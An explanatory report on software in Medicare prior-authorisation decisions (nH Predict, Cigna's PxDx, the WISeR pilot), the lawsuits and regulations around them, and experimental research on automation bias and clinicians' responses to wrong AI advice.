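Insurers make many prior authorisation decisions, particularly in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and older or with disabilities. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, these insurers made nearly 50 million such decisions in 2023, almost two per member, and refused 3.2 million requests. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, made fewer than 400,000 decisions.

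Software can check a request against a list of rules, predict how long a patient will need care, or sort requests so that human reviewers see only the doubtful ones. The three disputed systems use software in different ways.

| System | Decision | What the software does | Who signs a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How long to pay for a stay in a nursing facility | Estimates the stay from past patients | A physician, according to the insurer |
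| PxDx | Whether to pay for a test that the patient has already had | Compares the test with the diagnosis | A company doctor |
| WISeR | Whether Medicare will pay for certain outpatient treatments | Checks requests against Medicare's rules, partly with machine learning | A licensed clinician |

### nH Predict and the expected length of stay

After a serious illness or injury, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, reviews many of these stays for Medicare Advantage insurers and uses a tool called nH Predict. According to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, as summarised by Brown (2023), the tool compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function with a database of six million past patients, then predicts the patient's length of stay, medical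 needs and target discharge date.

Whatever the predicted length of stay, Medicare's rules cover care in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide. Suppose an 80-year-old man with a broken hip has a predicted stay of 17 days. He gets a chest infection in the first week and misses several days of physiotherapy, and on day 17 he still cannot get out of bed safely. The prediction may have been reasonable when he arrived, but it could not take into account his condition on day 17. It could also have been too short from the start if it was based on similar past patients whose insurers ended their stays too soon.

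The dispute is mainly about how staff used the estimate. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and reports that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 17-day prediction, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients, it would leave more room, because short stays could offset long ones. *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage* reports that the lawsuit goes further, alleging that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction, whether or not the patient needed the extra care.

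UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), where it calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps staff and families plan ahead. It says the cases are handled by about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals and may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

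Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose the coordinator for the man with the broken hip thinks he needs another week. Approving it would take his stay to 24 days, 41% over the prediction. If she has a 1% target and fears for her job, she may instead send the case to a medical director, even if she does not believe the estimate. If the director then ended the coverage, nH Predict's estimate would have determined when the case came up for refusal, although neither the tool nor the coordinator made the decision.

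The medical director is then the main safeguard, and how well this safeguard works depends partly on how many cases the coordinators refer. There are about 16 coordinators for each director. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a director working eight hours would have about half an hour per case, or six minutes if each coordinator referred five.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued the company in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses it of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care. The widely quoted "90% error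 rate" also comes from the lawsuit and is based on reversals among the few denials that patients appealed.

According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealth said at the time that it did not use nH Predict for coverage decisions and that the suit had "no merit". UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, that an affiliate insured Lokken and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. It denies nearly all the other allegations.

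In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, rest on a statement in the company's coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could win without proving that every affected patient needed more days of care, and one of their theories of damages is that members overpaid for a review they did not get (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

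The most informative ruling so far, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce performance evaluations and pay records, going back to November 2017, for staff who make recommendations about care after hospital. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data, so the documents may reveal more about pressure on staff than about the model's accuracy.

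The order also cites a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't isolate the software's effect, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, and these could also have raised the rate.

By autumn 2026 the court had not decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement or whether the case could proceed for all affected members. On 1 September it let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add the filed-rate defence, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose other new dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). An earlier order had scheduled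 the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool.

### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

The insurer Cigna used simpler software, closer to a fixed rule than to a prediction. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported on it for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. The algorithm, called PxDx, flagged bills for tests that were not on Cigna's list of acceptable tests for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

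Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total was about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each file. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna physician as saying "We literally click and submit", with 50 denials taking ten seconds.

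The report's count of denials supports a similar conclusion without relying on the timings. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. A month has about 730 hours, so even a doctor working day and night could have spent an average of no more than 44 seconds on each claim. In a 160-hour working month, the limit would be just under 10 seconds, even if the doctor did nothing else.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed the claim that its doctors rejected cases without examining them. It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Faster approvals are a benefit, but that purpose doesn't explain what the doctors contributed to the denials.

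A possible defence is that some denials need no medical judgement. If a plan never pays for a certain test with a certain diagnosis, reading the patient's file would not change the result, and a second might be enough to confirm the mismatch. But the diagnosis code may be wrong or incomplete, or the patient may have an unusual reason for needing the test, and only the file would show this. Rucker and colleagues write that insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review claims before the insurer rejects them for medical reasons. A decision that needs no judgement would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

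At this speed, doctors would not have had time to find the algorithm's mistakes, whether they trusted PxDx, distrusted it or barely thought about it. Former employees also told the reporters that Cigna knew many patients would pay the bills, typically a few hundred dollars, rather than appeal. If a patient pays for a mistaken denial instead of appealing, the doctor who signed it is unlikely to learn of the error.

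Members sued Cigna in California in 2023 over these reviews, and the suit is also unresolved. *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and Cigna until 23 December to respond.

### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, expanded prior authorisation in the traditional programme. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections into the spine for pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Emergency care is exempt.

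There is a serious argument for checking some of these services, because traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service and so gives them a financial interest in providing more. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, which found that average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on all the WISeR services.

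CMS hired a technology company in each state to review requests. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment, or they can treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If they treat first, they don't know whether they will be paid. CMS states that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay.

The companies receive a share of the savings from care that their reviews prevent. With a hypothetical 10% share, a company would earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 treatment and nothing by approving it. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that CMS will penalise inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates, which gives the companies a reason not to refuse everything. But a penalty based on appeals could miss many wrong refusals if few patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, only about 12% of denials led to an appeal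 in 2023.

Even if the clinician who signs a refusal receives none of this money, a company can influence clinicians indirectly, for example by employing too few of them to read each file or by asking for an explanation only when they approve a case that the software flagged. Nobody has shown that a WISeR company does either.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere Health, the company that handles Texas requests, as saying that it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of Texas requests were approved on the first attempt. Some of the rest may have lacked paperwork and not been refused. If software approves the clear cases, clinicians see only requests that failed an automatic check, which can affect how they read those requests even if the software never recommends a denial.

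The best evidence on results so far is a research letter in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They compared how use of these services changed in the six states and elsewhere between the two years before the launch and the first half of 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that visits for the spinal injections fell by 15.0% and visits for the other services by 19.5%, relative to the trend in other states. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need approval, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

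The comparison cannot separate wasteful care from necessary care, as Neprash says. It also counts treatments that patients gave up on, even if nobody refused them. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, describes driving for ten hours over two trips to get one injection. His clinic then asked him to make another visit to fill in a form, and he has not gone. If he never has another injection, usage will fall even though no algorithm or clinician refused it.

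Official records raise concerns about how CMS introduced the programme. Fu reported in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, determined in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. This finding concerns procedure, not the accuracy of the decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and received about 1,800 pages. The group says that in the first three months CMS questioned at least four of the six companies or asked them for plans to correct problems, including slow responses and technical failures.

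TechTarget also reports critics' argument that a clinician's sign-off cannot overcome automation bias, especially under a heavy workload. Having 200 cases to finish by evening would be a problem even for a clinician who distrusted the software.

### The federal rule and state laws

A federal rule that has applied to Medicare Advantage since January 2024 requires insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before refusing care as medically unnecessary, an insurer must have a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise review the case. Under CMS guidance from February 2024, an insurer may use software like nH Predict to predict a length of stay, but it cannot end coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

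Under this rule, someone must check on day 17 whether the man with the broken hip still needs daily skilled care. Lokken's coverage ended in 2022, before the rule took effect.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers under state regulation. Software used in their reviews must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and cannot rely solely on group data. It may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, a decision reserved for a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue. Other states have passed laws with similar aims, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. However, state law often does not apply to Medicare Advantage, as the dismissed claims against UnitedHealth illustrate.

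Neither the federal rule nor SB 1120 sets a minimum time for the clinician's review. A company can therefore have a qualified clinician sign every refusal without giving them enough time to consider the patient.

### What a signature proves

A signature on a coverage decision identifies who took responsibility for it, but does not show that this person read the file. Signing at a rate of 1.2 seconds a case suggests that they did not. A longer time is not proof of review either, because a doctor may have the file open while talking on the phone.

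A log made while the doctor is working would be better evidence. It could record when the doctor opened the file, which notes they viewed and when they signed. It could also record the software's recommendation separately from the doctor's decision, so an auditor could see how often the two differed. If a doctor agreed with the software in all of 5,000 cases, the auditor would have good reason to read some of the files.

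The written reason is informative if it contains facts about the patient. "No longer meets criteria for skilled care" would fit thousands of people. "Walks 50 metres with a frame, has no wound that needs dressing, and his daughter can help at home" can be checked against the notes, and would be false for a man who cannot get out of bed. Insurers could produce convincing reasons automatically, particularly with a language model, so an auditor would still have to compare a sample with the original records.

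To understand why a doctor agreed, an auditor would also need to know how many cases the doctor had to finish, what targets applied to the doctor and to the coordinators who referred the cases, and whether anyone's pay or job depended on the results.

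## Why staff defer to automated advice, and how deference is measured

Automation bias differs from pressure to meet a target because staff with the bias believe the advice or check it too little. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s from research on aviation. Goddard and colleagues later searched research from several fields on how often the bias occurs and why, and found 74 relevant studies among 13,821 papers.

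### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons for deference, and each predicts that it will be worst in different circumstances.

| Explanation | Staff should defer more when | Example at triage |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Checking or disagreeing takes more work | Changing a level means filling in another screen |
| Trust from past accuracy | The system has usually been right | The nurse has seen no mistakes for a month |
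| Divided attention | Other tasks compete for attention | The nurse is also watching six people in the waiting room |
| Perceived authority | The advice seems more expert than they are | A new nurse assumes that the software knows more about heart attacks |
| Diffused responsibility | Somebody or something else seems to answer for the result | The nurse expects the doctor or the software to catch any error |

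Accepting a triage level on the screen is easier than repeating the assessment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argue that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information. If so, people who check more should make fewer errors, and some evidence supports this. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, found that the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people verified the software's output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites a similar link between looking things up and making fewer commission errors. But it also cites participants who opened enough information to see that the advice was wrong and still made the error, because they did not take in what they had looked at.

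Because people trust a better system more, they can be less prepared for its mistakes. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), cites experiments in which people monitored a highly but not perfectly reliable system less carefully, and others in which lower reliability kept them alert. She also describes reliance as a trade-off between trust in the system and confidence in oneself. This may be why experience has mixed effects. In Goddard's own experiment with GPs, those with more years in practice changed their prescriptions less often after seeing advice. Experience with the software can have the opposite effect, because familiarity may make people less sensitive to its errors, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*.

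The attention explanation comes mainly from research on complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A nurse who deals with one patient at a time should therefore be at less risk than one who also answers the phone. The effect of time pressure is harder to predict. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which they depended on it less. Goddard cites an experiment in which harder trials improved performance, perhaps because people examined the data more closely.

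If software has special authority, people should follow the same advice more readily when they think it comes from a machine. Goddard cites an experiment in which participants were inclined to trust an automated aid more than a human one. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three later studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no such preference. Participants making decisions about teachers were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, and the civil servants in the third study were less likely to. People may still defer to both, in which case the cause is respect for expertise in general. People might defer more to language models because they sound fluent and sure, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review from 2026, found no study that had tested this directly.

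Staff who hand a task to software may also feel less responsible for the result. If this explains deference, people who feel accountable for a decision should make fewer errors. Goddard found two studies in which researchers reduced automation bias by making participants accountable. In a third, researchers tried this without effect, but participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors. That third result is weaker support, because people who feel accountable may be more careful in general.

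In a real department, several of these causes usually occur together. A crowded waiting room divides the nurse's attention and also means that checking the advice delays more patients, so observing her there would not show which cause led her to defer.

### An experiment on the effort of disagreeing

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, separated some of the causes in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States, whom they recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Beside each table was a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They randomised three conditions:

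- Participants who rejected a figure either had to enter the correct one or could simply mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

Participants who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, as the effort explanation predicts. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

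The first three suggestions made no difference to later answers. This counts against the idea that people quickly form a lasting level of trust. However, three tables gave people little experience to judge from, and anyone who missed the early errors would have had little reason to lose trust. The bonus had no clear effect either.

Attitudes to AI, which about 1,230 participants had reported in a survey a week earlier, mattered more. Participants who liked AI accepted more of the wrong suggestions, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more of the right ones. But four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. They might have done worse than the enthusiasts with an aid that was right nine times in ten.

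The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias. It reports that participants corrected fewer errors when this took more effort or when they had a favourable view of AI, but does not mention that the extra effort left accuracy unchanged. Every group in the experiment worked with AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and they might have made many of the latter without AI. The participants were online workers doing a low-stakes task, and clinicians may behave differently.

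### When following the advice is reasonable

Suppose a nurse judges urgency correctly in 80% of cases and the software does so in 90%. If she cannot tell which of them is right when they disagree, she will make fewer errors by always following the software. Her deference is a fault only to the extent that she accepts bad advice she could have distinguished from good advice.

Whether advice helps therefore depends on how often it could help or harm, and on how much of each kind the person accepts:

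net gain = (*U* × *u*) − (*H* × *h*)

- *U* is the number of cases where the aid is right and the person was first wrong, and *u* is the share of that advice the person accepts.
- *H* is the number of cases where the aid is wrong and the person was first right, and *h* is the share of that advice the person accepts.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases at two hospitals that differ only in the accuracy of their software. At both, staff are right in 80% of cases before they see the advice, and they accept 70% of the useful advice and 40% of the harmful advice. Staff and software err independently.

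| | Aid right in 90% of cases | Aid right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right, person first wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Errors corrected (70% accepted) | 126 | 84 |
| Aid wrong, person first right | 80 | 320 |
| Errors introduced (40% accepted) | 32 | 128 |
| Net gain | +94 | −44 |
| Correct decisions after advice | 894 | 756 |

The same behaviour helps patients at the first hospital and harms them at the second. An aid breaks even when it is right in about 70% of cases. It can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the staff and still be useful, because staff accept good advice more readily than bad.

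At the first hospital, staff who accepted all the advice would gain 100 correct decisions, six more than staff there now gain by choosing which advice to accept. If they became better at spotting bad advice and accepted only 20% of it, they would gain 110, and their judgement would then improve on accepting everything. At the second hospital, accepting everything would lose 200 correct decisions, and staff would do best to ignore the aid unless they became much more selective. A nurse who moved from the first hospital to the second and kept the same habits would start to do harm, even though she was no more careless than before.

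The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, especially if the model learned nurses' shared mistakes from the triage levels they assigned. If staff and the 90% aid were both wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, the gain would fall from 94 to 82, because the aid would correct fewer of the staff's errors. The formula also counts all errors equally. If the 126 corrected errors were needless escalations and the 32 new ones were missed emergencies, a department that considers a missed emergency 50 times worse than a needless escalation would see the result as a heavy loss.

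In an experiment, Goddard asked 26 GPs to prescribe for 20 fictional patients each, then showed them advice that was right in 70% of cases. The GPs were right in 262 of 520 cases before seeing the advice and in 303 afterwards. They changed 68 wrong prescriptions to right ones and 27 right ones to wrong ones. If the GPs' errors and the errors in the advice were independent, these figures imply that the GPs accepted about 38% of the useful advice and 34% of the harmful advice, so they could barely tell the two apart and gained mainly because the advice was right more often than they were. Very few of the invited GPs took part, so others may be better or worse at judging the advice.

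### Why agreement cannot show bias

If each case at the first hospital has only two possible answers, staff and software finally agree in 898 of the 1,000 cases. In 740 of these, staff had reached the same answer before seeing the advice. The advice changed only 158 decisions, 126 for the better and 32 for the worse. An auditor who saw only the final agreement rate of about 90% could not work out how many decisions the advice changed, or how many of those changes were improvements.

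Agreement with the software overstates deference even in cases where the software was wrong. Staff agree with 52 of the 100 wrong answers, but in 20 of those cases they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

Goddard pooled four healthcare studies with an unaided control group, three on reading ECGs and one on spotting errors in drug orders. People who received wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without advice, so most of the agreement with the wrong advice would have occurred without it. Wrong advice raised the risk of an error by 26% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

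Comparison with a control group shows the average effect of advice but not which decisions it changed. To find those decisions, researchers need to record each person's judgement before revealing the advice. They can then count the cases in which someone went from right to wrong, which Goddard considers the clearest measure of automation bias. In four studies that she reviewed, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In the study with the 6% rate, the advice still improved accuracy overall, because twice as many decisions went from wrong to right.

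Recording a first judgement takes time, and people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it more than they otherwise would. The time between the two judgements also matters. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They found a right-to-wrong rate of about 7%. But experts may give different estimates of the same image on different days, so some of these changes might have happened without the AI, and a second unaided reading would show how many.

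Asking people whether they trust a system is easier but less informative than observing how they respond to its advice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly through participants' own reports. In Goddard's experiment, four GPs called the advice unreliable, yet all four had changed prescriptions after seeing it, and two had replaced at least one correct prescription with a wrong one.

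### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to move towards a first piece of information. That information can come from any source, and it may influence people even when they know it is irrelevant. Suppose a nurse thinks a man has a 10% risk of needing intensive care, sees the software's estimate of 30%, and settles on 20%. She has not adopted the software's answer, so a count of accepted advice would miss the software's influence. In automation bias, by contrast, people stop doing their own checking because a machine has supplied an answer. This can happen even when they are choosing between categories rather than estimating a number. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a system's output as one form of automation bias, but the two need different measurements.

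Researchers usually measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The nurse moved 10 points towards advice that was 20 points away, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the software's. A negative value means someone moved away from the advice, perhaps out of distrust. The formula does not work when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

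Some researchers use a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. This version can hide distrust. If the nurse had responded to the 30% by lowering her estimate from 10% to 0%, her ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5. This version gives 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25, as though she had moved a little towards the advice.

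Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, while GPs who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own, and its influence grew under time pressure. The researchers interpret this as anchoring bias, but note that moving halfway would generally be rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. Moving about halfway is therefore weak evidence of faulty judgement. It would be more worrying if the experts moved just as far when the AI was badly wrong as when it was right.

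### Rejecting good advice

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse". The opposite fault, "disuse", is rejecting an aid that would have helped. When Goddard wrote her thesis, clinical researchers had studied disuse far more deliberately than over-reliance.

Beck and colleagues cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall. This is a particular danger for triage tools with low thresholds, which produce many false alarms by design. The second department in the earlier threshold example had about 12 false alarms for each critically ill patient it found. A nurse who answers 12 flags and finds nothing may conclude that the tool is broken and ignore the next one. Strong and colleagues also found studies in which frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work, which gives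 her a practical reason to stop answering.

Suppose this happens at the hospital with the 90% aid, and staff now accept only 20% of the useful advice and 5% of the harmful advice. They correct 36 errors and introduce 4, so the net gain falls from 94 to 32. If managers counted only the errors that followed wrong advice, they would see a fall from 32 to 4 and think care had become safer. They would miss the 144 cases in which the software was right and staff kept their own wrong answer.

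## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

To find out what staff do when software is wrong, researchers can give clinicians cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of them, and count how often the clinicians follow it. The participants in these experiments were radiologists, pathologists, hospital clinicians and emergency doctors. None were triage nurses or eligibility assessors, so the results may not hold at a triage desk or on a home visit.

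### Mammograms with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, reports an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Every mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

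| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones, but neither figure measures their accuracy without advice. If they would have rated 55% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 35. The 60-point gap combines both effects, so it shows that the suggestions had a strong influence, but not how many errors they caused.

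*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These misses were omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also fixed their gaze less often and for less time in these cases. This is direct evidence that they checked less, which experiments that record only the final answer cannot provide. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

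People may respond in much the same way to a human adviser. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A department that replaced its software with advice from a senior colleague would therefore still have to consider the effect of wrong advice.

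### A model that relied on age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared diagnosis with and without AI assistance on a larger scale. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was to be a cause.

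Clinicians assessed two patients unaided and six with an AI's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. In an example from Michigan Engineering, the researchers had trained a model to predict a patient's age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the X-ray the model relied on.

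The unaided clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A heatmap of the age model could highlight the collarbones and spine instead of the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone unaware of this bias may not know how to interpret a highlighted collarbone.

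Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm is more definite than their estimate supports. Clinicians who saw a heatmap did 2.3 points better with the biased model (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). At the upper end of that interval, heatmaps would have removed nearly two-thirds of the harm.

Without heatmaps, a biased prediction reduced accuracy about four times as much as a standard one improved it. If clinicians always responded this way, the software would lower their average accuracy once more than about one in five predictions were biased. The figure is rough, partly because everyone did the unaided cases first, according to The Hospitalist, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones.

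Results with the standard model and the biased one differed by 14 points, compared with 60 for the inexperienced radiologists. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap may be smaller because these clinicians had symptoms and blood results that could contradict the software. Triage nurses are in a similar position because they can look at the patient and retake the pulse.

### A language model with inserted errors

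*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested wrong advice from a large language model. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions if they wished. The suggestions were unmodified for one group; for the other, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

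Physicians given the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately than the comparison group, but the review does not report the size of the effect. The comparison group also had the model, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with faulty suggestions did worse than they would have with no model, which is often the alternative in an ordinary hospital.

The physicians still followed some of the wrong advice after taking the course. They might have followed more of it without the course, but there was no untrained group to compare them with.

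### Pathologists and a working model

The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, published in March 2026, used real mistakes from a working model. Each of the 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, judged 20 images with and without the model. The model was trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and the experiment included images from two other collections. The model was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

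The right-to-wrong rate of about 7% depends on a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of the cutoff as the true value. If the true value is 28% and a pathologist lowers her estimate from 30% to 24% after seeing the model's estimate of 20%, her answer goes from right to wrong, though it moved only six points. A change from 80% to 50% would not count, because both estimates are above the cutoff.

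In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, experts followed the model across the 25% line. They corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Even so, their estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the mean distance from the true value fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The model would therefore be useful to a laboratory that only wanted better estimates, but a laboratory that used the 25% line to decide which samples to sequence would have reason to be cautious about using it.

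Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Right-to-wrong changes were equally common with and without it, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. In these cases, the final answers were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points), but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that experts relied more on the model under time pressure. Their average weight of advice, on the version that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

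A countdown is also an imperfect model of time pressure in practice. Rosbach and colleagues note that this pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A nurse with a full waiting room can take longer over one patient, but she knows the others will wait longer.

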